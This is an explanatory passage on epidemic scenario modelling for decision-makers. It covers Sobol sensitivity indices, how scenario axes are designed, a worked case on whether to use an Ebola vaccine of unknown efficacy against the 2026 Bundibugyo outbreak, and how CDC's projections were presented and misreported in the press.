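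The coefficient measures how consistently cases rise or fall with an input, not by how much. In a deterministic model, an input with a small but perfectly consistent effect can have a coefficient close to 1. The method also fails when the effect changes direction. In the simulations by Morgan and colleagues, strengthening a temporary restriction first lowered the total number of infections and then raised it. A rank correlation could be near zero in such a case, even though the strength of the restriction had a large effect on infections. *Strategic Control of Drug-Resistant HIV* (2025) uses Sobol indices instead for this reason.

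### Sobol indices

A Sobol index is the share of the variance in a model's results that comes from one input. *Identifiability of the spatial SEIR-HCD model of COVID-19 propagation* (2024) describes it as the expected reduction in variance if the modeller could fix that input's value. The first-order index, which covers the input's direct effect, is

variance of the average result at each value of the input ÷ total variance.

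If all nine combinations in the table at the start of this section are equally likely, the average number of cases is about 840 in the ideal column, 7,300 in the optimistic and 33,200 in the conservative. The variance of these three averages is 40% of the variance of all nine cells, so the first-order index for E is 40%. The same calculation with the row averages (1,050, 10,900 and 29,400) gives 28% for R0. The remaining 31% (the shares sum to 99% because of rounding) comes from the interaction between E and R0, since a weak programme adds more cases when R0 is high.

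An input's total-order index adds its interactions to its direct effect. It is 72% for E and 60% for R0. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. Learning the true R0 would thus remove 28% of the variance on average, and learning the true E would remove 40%. Neither three efficacy scenarios nor a set of rank correlations can provide this information.

Each input's share of the variance depends on which result the modeller analyses and on the date. Most of the variance in the table comes from the single cell with 71,700 cases. If the modeller uses the logarithm of the case count, so that a doubling counts equally at any size, E accounts for 54% of the variance, R0 for 43% and the interaction for only 3%. In *Identifiability of the spatial SEIR-HCD model*, the indices for several inputs decline gradually during the epidemic.

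Estimating Sobol indices takes many model runs. With continuous inputs, the usual procedure draws two separate samples of N parameter sets. Then, for each input, it copies the first sample and replaces that input's values with those from the second. For d inputs this takes N(d + 2) runs, or N(2d + 2) in a fuller version that can also measure interactions between pairs. *DEpiABS* (2026), an epidemic model that simulates individuals, uses the fuller version with an N of 1,024. At that N, five inputs would take 7,168 runs in the usual version and 12,288 in the fuller one.

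Stochastic models need more runs because, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) stresses, the modeller must separate the random variation between runs from the effect of the inputs. Averaging 100 runs for each parameter set would raise the total from 7,168 runs to more than 700,000. *Mathematical Framework for Epidemic Dynamics* (2025) reduces the computation by approximating the model with polynomials and calculating the indices from those. This saves the most time for slow models, provided that the polynomials fit well.

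Some modellers include interventions among the inputs. *Integrating Household Dynamics in Stochastic Epidemic Modeling* (2026) includes policies aimed at different parts of a population, and attributes about 35% of the variance in the epidemic threshold to the direct effect of the policy targeting the group most active in public. A health ministry could use this result to choose policies, which it could not do with an equally high index for R0.

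### What decision-makers control and what they don't

Runge and colleagues base their guide to scenario design on this difference. They call each factor that varies between scenarios an "axis", and separate interventions, which a decision-maker at least partly controls, from uncertainties, which the decision-maker doesn't control. They also list six purposes for a set of scenarios and classify the Hub's first 17 rounds by purpose.

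| Purpose | Typical axes | Question | Hub rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Two interventions | Which option works better? | 3 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Two uncertainties | Which unknown matters more? | 1 |
| Situational awareness | Two uncertainties | What might we have to prepare for? | 6 |
| Horizon scanning | Two uncertainties, with extreme values | What could take us by surprise? | 1 |
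| Forecasting | Two uncertainties, with a probability for each scenario | What is likely to happen? | 0 |
| Value of information | One intervention and one uncertainty | Does the best option depend on the unknown? | 6 |

A factor can change from a decision to an uncertainty as an epidemic goes on. Runge and colleagues counted vaccination and social distancing as decisions in the Hub's first four rounds, because health agencies were still working out how strongly to promote them. They counted both as uncertainties in the fifth round, in May 2021, when agencies seemed resigned to whatever the public chose to do.

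Population effectiveness, E, mixes the two types. In the invented outbreak, officials can add isolation beds and hire more contact tracers, but they can't decide how many patients will agree to enter a ward. If an axis labelled "programme quality" runs from 30% to 72%, officials may think they can choose 72%. Separate axes for the number of beds and patients' cooperation would be clearer.

Runge and colleagues consider value-of-information designs the most important for decisions. In the Hub's ninth round, an example of this design, nine teams projected the US epidemic with and without vaccination of children aged 5–11, and with and without a new variant that was 50% more transmissible (Borchering, Mullany and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years*).

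| | Cases averted by vaccinating children | Reduction in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No new variant | About 430,000 | 7.2% |
| New variant | About 860,000 | 10.1% |

Vaccination was worthwhile in both rows, so officials could decide without knowing whether a variant would appear. Vaccination averted twice as many cases with the variant, partly because the epidemic was larger and partly because vaccination prevented a larger share of cases. The difference in the percentage of cases prevented is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

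The teams also assumed that the vaccine would work as well against the new variant as against the existing one. A later round, reported in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025), tested something close to that assumption. It crossed three vaccine recommendations (none, high-risk groups only, and everyone eligible) with two rates of immune escape, which reduced protection against infection by 20% or 50% a year. Recommending the vaccine to everyone eligible cut hospital admissions by 15% at the lower rate and 11% at the higher rate. More immune escape therefore reduced the vaccine's percentage benefit, whereas a more transmissible variant had increased it in the earlier round.

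In the later round, immune escape affected hospital admissions more than the vaccine recommendation did. Admissions ranged from 550,000 in the best combination to 931,000 in the worst. Recommending the vaccine to everyone while immune escape stayed high lowered the worst figure to 814,000, and lower immune escape accounted for the rest of the drop. Comparing only the three recommendations at one rate of escape, whether high or low, would have missed most of the range.

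The scenarios in these rounds did not vary vaccine effectiveness. The 2024–25 teams assumed 75% effectiveness against hospital admission when the vaccine was released. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* describes an earlier round with the same layout, which assumed 65% effectiveness against symptomatic infection. A reader who doubted those figures could not look up the result for a weaker vaccine.

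The preferred intervention did not change with the uncertainty in any of the six value-of-information rounds. Runge and colleagues call this a relief for decision-makers, but ask whether the Hub had chosen the uncertainties most relevant to the decisions. The Hub could not test many uncertainties, because even four scenarios take time. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, report an average of five weeks from design to publication. One round became obsolete before its release because Omicron emerged.

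### When the best choice changes

Other studies have found such reversals. In the comparison of 37 Ebola models described earlier, the better choice between community and funeral measures depended on how large a reduction responders could achieve with each. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* also tested improving hospitalisation, which generally led to the most cases when all three interventions were equally effective. Applying one efficacy range to all three would hide differences in what each can achieve in practice.

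Li, Ferrari and colleagues then compared what the interventions could achieve on a limited budget. They gave each intervention one of three cost curves: cheap and effective, expensive and effective, or cheap but never more than 75% effective. This gave 27 combinations of curves, or 999 when each was paired with each of the 37 models. With a low budget, the community measure was best on average in 16 of the 27 cost combinations, but the funeral measure was best on average in 22 of the 37 models.

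They also calculated how much the number of cases would fall if responders learned the truth before choosing an intervention. With a low budget, the intervention with the best average result led to an average of 1,829 cases. If responders knew which of the 999 combinations was true and chose the best intervention for it, the average would fall to 1,486, a reduction of 18.7%. The table gives the reduction for each budget and each kind of knowledge.

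| Budget | Learning everything | Learning which epidemic model is right | Learning the cost curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.7% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Medium | 41.5% | 33.6% | 13.1% |
| High | 57.3% | 52.6% | 4.8% |

When money is scarce, learning what the interventions can achieve is worth about as much as understanding the epidemic, but when it is plentiful, the cost curves hardly affect the choice and most of the value lies in finding the right model. These percentages depend on invented cost curves and on weighting every model equally, so they are better evidence for the method than for how to spend an Ebola research budget.

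The background epidemic can change the value of an intervention even when its efficacy is fixed. In *The potential impact of a “curative intervention” for HIV*, Beacroft and Hallett modelled a hypothetical cure under three epidemic scenarios. The cure reaches 10% of eligible people in South Africa each year from 2040, with no relapse or reinfection. In the pessimistic scenario, treatment coverage never improves. In the optimistic one, better treatment, a vaccine and other measures nearly end transmission by 2050.

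Over 20 years, the cure averted 13 times as many infections in the pessimistic epidemic as in the optimistic one, because there were about four times as many people to cure and each cure prevented about three times as many infections (0.54, compared with 0.18). Varying only the cure's efficacy would not have shown this difference.

The value of giving the cure only to people at higher risk also depended on the background epidemic. This restriction raised the number of infections averted per cure from 0.54 to 0.62 in the pessimistic epidemic, but lowered it from 0.18 to 0.10 in the optimistic one. Prioritising people aged 15 to 24 was better than either approach in all three epidemics, so a planner could choose that option without knowing which epidemic to expect. Whether cured people could catch HIV again mattered even more. If they could, the cure might increase new infections in the neutral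 and pessimistic epidemics, because it would return people to the susceptible population.

Interventions do not always achieve more in a worse epidemic. *Modeling the 2022 Mpox Outbreak with a Mechanistic Network Model* (Crenshaw and Onnela, 2025) simulated 10,000 men who have sex with men in the United States. Vaccination began on day 30, and on day 70 the men halved their chance of having a one-time partner. The optimistic disease assumptions were a long incubation period and two weeks of infectiousness, and the pessimistic ones were a short incubation period and four weeks of infectiousness. The table gives the share of men infected after 250 days.

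| Assumptions | No intervention | Intervention | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic disease | 11.4% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Main analysis | 16.0% | 11.3% | 29% |
| Pessimistic disease | 16.6% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Main disease values, partial isolation | 26.4% | 20.6% | 22% |

Here the interventions prevented more infections under the optimistic disease assumptions than under the pessimistic ones, in both absolute and relative terms. A likely reason is that a faster outbreak infects more people before day 70. The HIV cure could add little in the optimistic epidemic because other measures had already almost stopped transmission. Crenshaw and Onnela found the same effect only when the most optimistic disease values were combined with a low chance of transmission per contact, which left almost no outbreak to prevent.

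They also crossed the strength of the behaviour change (25%, 50% or 75%) with the starting dates of behaviour change and vaccination. In the main analysis, the share infected ranged from 15.2% with the weakest and latest behaviour change to 1.3% with the strongest and earliest. These results all assume that men isolate completely after diagnosis. In the last row of the table, diagnosed men avoid one-time partners but only halve their contact with regular ones. This weaker isolation alone raises the share infected without any intervention from 16.0% to 26.4%, or about ten percentage points, while vaccination and behaviour change together lower it by about five points in the main analysis.

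## A worked case: a vaccine of unknown efficacy in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

In 2026, officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had to decide whether to use a vaccine without knowing its efficacy, its likely reach or the R0 of the outbreak. The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May, after laboratories confirmed Bundibugyo virus in Ituri Province. The virus had caused only two known outbreaks before, and the only licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets a different species, formerly called Zaire virus.

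Ervebo was still an obvious candidate. *Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (Kuppalli, Lokudu and colleagues, 2026) puts its effectiveness against the Zaire species at 84% to 98% in the DRC's 2018–20 outbreak, and the global stockpile held about 500,000 doses. The vaccine trains the immune system on a surface protein from the Zaire species, so it can protect against Bundibugyo virus only if the immune response also works against that virus's version of the protein.

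### What the evidence said about efficacy

The animal results conflict. *Antibodies Cross-Reactive with Bundibugyo Virus in Ferrets Vaccinated with Ebola Virus Vaccine* (Wight, Schulz and Banadyga, 2026) describes two earlier studies in macaques. In one, a single dose of the Ervebo vaccine protected three of four animals from Bundibugyo virus. In the other, a blend of Ervebo and a similar vaccine against Sudan virus protected one of three, but the Sudan vaccine followed by an Ervebo booster protected three of three.

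Groups this small barely narrow the range. With three of four animals protected, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share protected runs from 19% to 99%. This share also differs from the efficacy, because some unvaccinated macaques survive infection. If the virus killed two-thirds of unvaccinated macaques, a one-in-four risk of death after vaccination would mean an efficacy against death of 62.5%, not 75%.

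Antibody studies consistently show that vaccinated animals and people respond to Bundibugyo virus, but more weakly than to the Zaire species. In ferrets, Wight and colleagues found average antibody levels about 3.4 times lower. *Cross-reactive Bundibugyo antibody responses after licensed Ebola vaccines* (Lhomme, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a sixfold difference in human samples taken 28 days after an Ervebo dose, with a median response of 282 against Bundibugyo virus and 1,788 against the Zaire species. CIDRAP's news report on the published study, *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus*, gives a gap of about eightfold after three months.

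Nobody knows what level of antibodies protects a person from Bundibugyo virus, so an antibody response eight times lower does not imply that efficacy would fall eightfold, from 84–98% to about 11–12%. If a low level is enough, Ervebo might work almost as well as it does against the Zaire species, but if not, it might do nothing. The response also seems to vary between places. Kuppalli and colleagues cite a study of 1,081 vaccinated people in the DRC, in which about half of those in Beni had antibodies that reacted to Bundibugyo virus, while the pattern in Mbandaka was markedly different.

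The outbreak provided some observational data. By 24 June the health ministry's database held more than 1,000 confirmed cases. Nine of these patients had previously received Ervebo, and all nine survived. If the vaccine did nothing and each patient had a 25% chance of dying, all nine would survive about 8% of the time. If the chance of dying was 50%, all nine would survive only 0.2% of the time. At one hospital, eight health workers developed probable Bundibugyo virus disease after exposure to the same patient. The three who had received Ervebo survived, and the other five died.

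Kuppalli and colleagues treat these observations as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Most of the vaccination histories came from interviews and case forms, so a vaccinated patient who died quickly might not have been counted. The health workers' infections were not laboratory-confirmed, and vaccinated people may have differed in their exposure or access to care.

The same data say very little about protection against infection. A rough estimate compares the odds of vaccination among cases with the odds in the population they come from:

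efficacy = 1 - (odds among cases / odds in the population).

Nine of 1,000 patients (0.9%) had been vaccinated. The estimated efficacy would be 10% if 1% of the local population had received Ervebo, and 55% if 2% had. The estimate therefore depends on how many of the more than 200,000 people who received the vaccine in the DRC in 2018–20 lived where the virus was spreading in 2026, and on whether the database missed any vaccinated patients.

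A modeller could therefore justify a conservative value of zero and take the ideal value from the 84% to 98% achieved against the Zaire species, but would have to use judgement to choose a value in between. Efficacy against death needs a separate range. In August, a World Health Organization (WHO) panel warned that Ervebo's efficacy against symptomatic disease and transmission might not be high, but said the vaccine might still prevent deaths, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*.

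### Whether to wait for a trial

On 28 May, WHO (2026) concluded that the evidence was too limited and inconsistent to estimate Ervebo's effectiveness, and recommended against using it outside controlled research. WHO updated its guidance on 31 August 2026 to take account of further animal, antibody and observational evidence. It found signs of possible cross-protection but still restricted the vaccine to research protocols, and called for a randomised trial among contacts of cases.

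Kuppalli and colleagues had argued in July for starting sooner while measuring the results. They wanted to offer the vaccine first to health workers and other responders, who face high exposure and are easy to follow up, and then perhaps to household contacts. They called this a "no-regret" approach because doses were available and Ervebo would at least protect people against the Zaire species, which circulates in the same region. They acknowledged that vaccination could divert scarce resources, and that communities might lose trust in the response if the vaccine failed.

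The DRC's government asked for doses from the global stockpile in August, and WHO (2026) welcomed their allocation on the 20th. The Tumaini trial vaccinated its first participant on 26 October, more than five months after the outbreak was declared. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) describes a design that can test several vaccines in parallel, starting with Ervebo, among contacts at high risk of infection.

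Two weeks later, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that runs Epicentre, asked for wider access to Ervebo. It argued in Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option* (2026) that trials would enrol only a small fraction of the people who could benefit, and that responders should no longer have to go through research protocols. Wider access would protect more people if Ervebo works, but it could also leave fewer unvaccinated contacts for the trial to randomise, which might delay the result.

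The Tumaini trial had produced no efficacy result by the end of November. *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), published by CEPI, the trial's main funder, reports that a vaccine from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India entered the trial on 30 November, with one from Moderna due to follow. By then the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases.

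Even a clear trial result might not give the efficacy against infection that a transmission model needs. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) describes the trial as testing protection against severe disease, death or both.

### The Stanford study: why vaccinating contacts did little

Jason Andrews of Stanford University and colleagues began modelling the problem in May, when WHO was first considering Ervebo. They compared vaccines of varying effectiveness alongside other control measures, and shared their findings with a WHO working group in August. Stanford University's *Model shows partial vaccine could contain Ebola outbreak* reports that a vaccine like Ervebo, assumed to give 45% protection against Bundibugyo virus, could contain transmission if responders used it broadly and quickly.

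Ring vaccination, the strategy WHO normally uses for Ebola, performed much less well. In this strategy, health workers vaccinate the contacts of each case, and often the contacts of those contacts. Andrews explained that this had limited benefit because about two-thirds of new cases were in people not on any contact list.

If vaccinators reach everyone on the lists in time, but nobody else, they can protect only the people who account for a third of new cases, so E is at most a third of the vaccine's efficacy. The table compares this with community-wide vaccination, using the two R0 estimates for Bundibugyo virus given earlier. To control the outbreak without other measures, E must exceed 27% if R0 is 1.37, and 60% if R0 is 2.51.

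| Efficacy against infection | E from ring vaccination | Community coverage needed if R0 = 1.37 | Community coverage needed if R0 = 2.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 45% | 15% | 60% | Impossible |
| 90% | 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 100% | 33% | 27% | 60% |

Ring vaccination alone fails at the higher R0 even with a perfect vaccine, and at the lower R0 it succeeds only if efficacy is above about 81%. Real programmes would probably do worse, because protection takes time to develop. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) reports that in ring vaccination against the Zaire species, most infections occurred in the first nine days after the dose. Vaccinating contacts of contacts could improve results by protecting some people whom tracers would otherwise have missed.

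Community-wide vaccination doesn't depend on contact lists, and Andrews and colleagues found it more effective, but it would take millions of doses. In a population of five million, the 500,000 doses in the stockpile would cover 10% of people. With 45% efficacy and random mixing, E would be only 4.5%.

Ring vaccination has worked better elsewhere. *Vaccination strategies for Ebola in the democratic republic of Congo* (Ajelli, Muyembe and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it averted 54% and 63% of cases in two areas during the 2018–20 outbreak, when the vaccine matched the virus, and was the most efficient strategy per dose. *Effectiveness of Ring Vaccination as Control Strategy for Ebola Virus Disease* (Kucharski, Eggo and colleagues, 2016) found that adding ring vaccination at the start of the West African epidemic might not have contained it, but that it could help eliminate the disease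 where transmission was less intense or other control measures worked better. Those conditions were largely missing in Ituri, where conflict had displaced nearly a million people and responders could not keep up with new contacts.

### Required reach in 49 health zones

*How Does Health-Zone-Specific Transmission Shape the Potential Impact of Ring Vaccination*, a July 2026 preprint, examined 49 affected health zones, the districts through which the DRC organises health care. It worked backwards from a given benefit to the reach that ring vaccination would need in each zone.

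The study used 64 official situation reports to estimate current transmission in each zone. It then used a branching process to run pairs of 42-day simulations, one with ring vaccination and one without. The 60 scenarios combined five levels of vaccine efficacy, three assumptions about timing and four levels of additional control from other measures. In each scenario, reach varied from 5% to 100%.

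Here reach means the proportion of eligible contacts and contacts of contacts whom health workers identify, find, persuade and vaccinate in time. The table gives the lowest reach that reduced average case numbers by at least 25%.

| Health zone | Operational priority score (out of 16) | Reach needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bunia | 14 | 64% |
| Mongbwalu | 14 | 71–74% |
| Rwampara | 14 | 83% |
| Nizi | 11 | 55–56% |
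| Bambu | 11 | 57% |
| Katwa | 11 | 60% |
| Butembo | 11 | 62% |
| Nyankunde | not given | Not achieved at 100% |

No zone achieved a 50% reduction, even at full reach. The short horizon probably explains part of this. Six weeks is about three generations of cases, and some of that time passes before vaccinated people have any protection.

All the thresholds in the table are above 50%, while contact lists captured only about a third of new cases. The two measures differ slightly, since the thresholds are shares of contacts and the contact-list figure is a share of people who became ill. But if tracers miss most of the people who become ill, an effective reach of 55% seems implausible. Three of the zones with the highest priority scores also needed a higher reach than four zones with lower scores, so sending vaccine to the highest-priority zones first would not necessarily prevent the most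 cases per dose.

If E is efficacy times reach, a zone that needs 64% reach with one vaccine would need 96% with a vaccine two-thirds as effective, and could not meet the target with a vaccine half as effective, even at 100% reach. Responders can improve reach during an outbreak by hiring tracers or gaining a community's trust, but they can't improve the efficacy of the vaccine they have.

The thresholds are less precise than they look. Only 21 zones had enough data for analysis, and only 13 had a usable estimate of current transmission. Five of those required simulating two plausible versions of the data. WHO's assumptions about when infections occur made the target harder to reach, and the model's short-term predictions were less reliable than expected. Akem (2026), announcing the preprint to immunisation specialists, warned against reading the thresholds as forecasts, rules for allocating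 vaccine or coverage targets.

### Which decisions depended on efficacy

The next table shows how much the vaccine's efficacy matters to the choice in the invented outbreak. It adds ring vaccination to the three isolation programmes, again with an R0 of 2.5 and 400 current cases. The figures are new cases over 90 days, assuming that vaccinators reach the people who account for a third of new cases, that protection is immediate, and that vaccination and isolation act independently.

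| Isolation | No vaccine effect | 45% efficacy | 90% efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 820 | 560 | 380 |
| Optimistic | 6,100 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| Conservative | 25,900 | 12,000 | 5,200 |

Better isolation greatly reduces cases in every column, so officials could put isolation first without knowing Ervebo's efficacy. The same is true of contact tracing, which helps responders isolate patients sooner even if the vaccine is useless, and helps them reach more people with the vaccine if it works. Andrews and colleagues likewise found that case finding, isolation and contact tracing produced the largest reductions in deaths on their own, even when they assumed a highly effective vaccine.

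Whether vaccination brings the outbreak under control depends on efficacy only in the middle row, where the outbreak grows with 45% efficacy (Re = 1.08) and shrinks with 90% (Re = 0.89). Under ideal isolation it shrinks without a vaccine, and under conservative isolation it grows even with a perfect one.

The ranking of measures can also change with the assumed vaccine efficacy. Starting from conservative isolation with no vaccine, improving isolation to the optimistic level prevents more cases than adding a vaccine with 45% efficacy, but slightly fewer than adding one with 90%. The two options prevent the same number of cases at an efficacy of about 81%. This comparison favors the vaccine because it assumes that protection is immediate and that all listed contacts are vaccinated.

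Efficacy matters most if vaccination takes staff away from other work. Suppose the optimistic programme would isolate 70% of patients, but only 60% if some of its staff join the vaccination teams. Before counting any protection from the vaccine, Re then rises from 1.28 to 1.45. If the vaccine has no effect, the 90-day total rises from 6,100 cases to 10,700. With 20% efficacy the total is 7,900, still worse than not vaccinating, and with 45% it is 5,300. The break-even efficacy is about 36%, or about 72% if vaccinators can protect only half as many of the people at risk.

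Vaccination is therefore a "no-regret" policy only if it has its own staff, or at least does not weaken isolation. Ervebo's plausible efficacy ranges from well below 36% to well above it. A trial is most useful in this situation because its result could change the decision. If vaccination takes nothing away from isolation, any positive efficacy against infection reduces cases, and the remaining questions are about money, safety and trust.

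The case for vaccinating health workers depends less on these calculations, because it doesn't require the vaccine to slow transmission. If WHO's panel is right that Ervebo may prevent deaths but few infections, the outbreak would roughly follow the "no vaccine effect" column. But if health workers had a 5% chance of infection and half of those infected died, a vaccine with 45% efficacy against death would still save about 11 lives per 1,000 workers vaccinated, provided they took the same precautions as before.

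## Presenting the scenarios side by side to decision-makers

CDC published its isolation scenarios for the Bundibugyo outbreak on 5 June 2026, three weeks after the DRC declared it, and presented them to journalists that afternoon. Readers can trace a few numbers from the model to the headlines using the report, a transcript of the briefing and the news coverage.

### What CDC ran

Mooring and colleagues used a branching process in which each simulated outbreak began with one person infected from an animal source. They didn't know how many people had died by 24 May, so they assumed 50, 100 or 200 deaths. For each figure, they ran the model until they had 500 simulated outbreaks that reached that number by 24 May and had their first death by 24 April. They discarded the rest.

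The modellers then projected the accepted outbreaks forward to 22 August with 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients isolated, on average two days after symptoms began. All four projections use the same 500 outbreaks, so the differences between isolation levels don't come from different starting points. Three death counts and four isolation levels make 12 scenarios. The modellers chose the 95% level to estimate a lower bound on transmission, so it represents an ideal case, not a target.

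The table gives the share of simulations in each category if 50 people had died by 24 May. Dashes mark results that the report shows only in a bar chart. The 15%, 20% and 5% come from subtraction.

| Patients isolated | CDC's label | Under 10,000 cases | 10,000–19,999 cases | 20,000 cases or more | 4,000 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Poor | 15% | 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | Moderate | – | – | 17% | 22% |
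| 70% | High | 94% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 95% | Extremely high | – | – | – | – |

The abstract compares the first and third rows using different cutoffs. It reports a 65% chance of more than 20,000 cases with poor isolation, and a one in 20 chance of at least 10,000 with high isolation. The chances are 65% and 1% if both rows use the 20,000 cutoff, or 85% and 6% if both use 10,000.

The abstract also omits the assumption of 50 deaths from these two results, although the report's summary box states it for the second. The omission matters because 50 was the lowest of the three assumed counts. When the model assumed 100 deaths, 76% of simulations with poor isolation reached 20,000 cases. The DRC had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths by 24 May. These figures don't clearly support assuming 50, but the charts for 100 and 200 deaths are in a supplement.

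Each row also combines simulations with very different levels of transmission. With 70% of patients isolated and 50 deaths assumed, no simulation with an R0 below the median reached 2,000 deaths, but 20% of those above it did. An official who saw only the combined figure of 10% would not know that the risk came entirely from the more transmissible half.

### From simulations to headlines

CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) is the transcript of a briefing for reporters. Jason Asher, who directs the agency's forecasting centre, began by warning that "A scenario is not a forecast. It is a planning tool." He then said that with 20% isolation, the model projected more than 20,000 cases "in 2 out of 3 of our scenarios".

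The 65% is a share of the simulations within one scenario. A listener could easily have thought Asher meant eight of the 12 scenarios, or two of the three assumed death counts. Later in the briefing, he correctly referred to "about two-thirds of the simulations".

Two reporters asked which scenario matched actual conditions. Satish Pillai, who led CDC's Ebola response, said that nobody knew the percentage but that he believed it was at the lower end of the range. The published report did not include this judgement, which anyone using the projections needed.

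In one scenario, 65% of the simulations exceeded 20,000 cases, and headlines led with the 20,000 figure. ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026) opens by describing a "strong likelihood" of passing that number without urgent action. AONL, a US association of nurse leaders, then dropped the uncertainty when it summarised the article for its members. Its summary, *CDC cautions Ebola could resemble 2014-2016 outbreak without interventions* (2026), states that the outbreak "will surpass" 20,000 cases without urgent preventive measures.

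One version of a news story also left the probability out of a direct quotation. NPR Illinois' *CDC report* (2026) includes Asher's words about two out of three scenarios, but WNYC's *CDC report*, another version of the same story, ends the quotation at "more than 20,000 cases are projected". The shorter version avoids Asher's mistake, but it omits the fact that a third of the simulations stayed below 20,000.

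*Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20K cases* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the scenarios as "spanning from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000". This presents 10,000 cases as the best available outcome, when it was only the boundary between two categories in CDC's chart. With 70% isolation, 94% of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases.

Céline Gounder, a physician and journalist who attended the briefing, turned a conditional probability into a forecast. In *CDC Says the Outbreak Could Reach 20,000 Cases. Here’s What That Means*, she gives a 65% chance of exceeding 20,000 cases "at current isolation levels", although Pillai had declined to give a percentage. She also compares a contact-tracing figure of 57.8% with a "70% threshold" from CDC's model. The model's 70% is the share of patients isolated, not of contacts traced, and the modellers chose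 it as one of four values to test without identifying it as a threshold.

The Express Tribune's *US warns Ebola outbreak on scale of largest 'is possible'* was more careful, reporting that the 65% figure assumes poor isolation and no other interventions.

Results also change as they pass through a government. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and officials who had worked on COVID-19 in 13 countries and jurisdictions. They use "re-translation" to mean a non-modeller explaining a result to the next person. A modeller can prepare for this by putting the condition and the probability in the same sentence: "If responders isolate only 20% of patients, and if 50 people had died by 24 May, the model gives a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August." The sentence is clumsy, but a journalist who shortens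 it has to choose what to remove.

### Tables, bars, curves and cases averted

Charts that compare alternative futures were fairly rare early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examines 57 charts of forecasts and projections, 48 of which quantified uncertainty. Among those 48 charts, 29 used prediction intervals and 14 compared models or scenarios. Only five of the 14 showed multiple hypothetical outcomes.

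CDC used stacked bars for the Ebola projections. Mooring and colleagues drew one bar for each isolation level and divided it to show the share of simulations in each outbreak-size category. Readers can easily compare the chance of a very large outbreak across programmes, but they can't see when cases would occur. The top category also has no upper limit, so outbreaks of 21,000 and 100,000 cases look the same. It may be open-ended partly because the model stopped a simulation once it reached 5,000 deaths.

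A table suits readers who need exact values, and it can include measures other than the reproduction number. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees in Uganda and the UK reported that policymakers understood doubling times, and the time until cases reached a given level, more readily than R. The table below gives these measures for the three sets in the invented outbreak, with R0 at 2.5 and 400 current cases. The last two columns show cases averted against two baselines.

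| Set | New cases in 90 days | Growth | First generation with 1,000 new cases | Averted, compared with no programme | Averted, compared with the conservative programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 820 | Halves every 29 days | Never | 161,300 (99%) | 25,100 (97%) |
| Optimistic | 6,100 | Doubles every 43 days | Day 60 | 156,000 (96%) | 19,800 (76%) |
| Conservative | 25,900 | Doubles every 19 days | Day 30 | 136,200 (84%) | – |

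Without a programme, the same arithmetic gives about 162,100 new cases. The three programmes avert 84%, 96% and 99% of these, so they look similar even though only the ideal one controls the outbreak. The projections for Liberia had the same problem. The last column is the relevant one for officials who already have the conservative programme and are deciding whether to improve it.

The "no programme" baseline is also the least reliable number in the comparison, because people would change their behaviour long before an outbreak reached 162,100 cases. The number of cases averted may be more useful after an outbreak. A Canadian minister suggested that modellers estimate what would have happened if the government had not acted, and Hadley and colleagues describe this as a new way to show the value of a response.

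Epidemic curves are the best way to show how scenarios differ in timing. Interviewees from six countries told Hadley and colleagues that modellers had presented options to policymakers, often by redrawing an epidemic curve with different values of one important parameter. In June 2021, the UK modelling group SPI-M-O used a "rainbow diagram" with a separate projection for each plausible reproduction number after restrictions were eased.

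Modelling teams disagreed mainly about whether to show decision-makers a central estimate. Many stopped showing a median because policymakers concentrated on its exact values. Modellers in New Zealand instead showed 10 to 15 simulated trajectories, picked roughly at random from within a band, which conveyed that any of them could happen. But officials in South Korea found several estimates hard to interpret and wanted to know whether cases were going up or down, so modellers there switched to a single best-estimate curve for the next wave. A best estimate makes sense for forecasting next month's hospital admissions, but a central estimate across several efficacy scenarios would represent a programme that nobody had proposed.

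Hadley and colleagues also recommend using the same vertical axis for every scenario. In the invented outbreak, the ideal curve would look almost flat on an axis that reaches 26,000 cases, rising to 3% of its height, which accurately shows the difference between the scenarios. If each scenario had its own axis, the ideal and conservative totals would reach the same height on the page.

Researchers have tested few of these choices on readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people produced thousands of pandemic charts but evaluated few of them. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. In its first experiment, 1,200 Californians rated their own and other people's risk before and after seeing one of 16 charts of the same deaths. Charts of cumulative deaths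 raised the ratings by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, while charts of weekly deaths had no clear effect.

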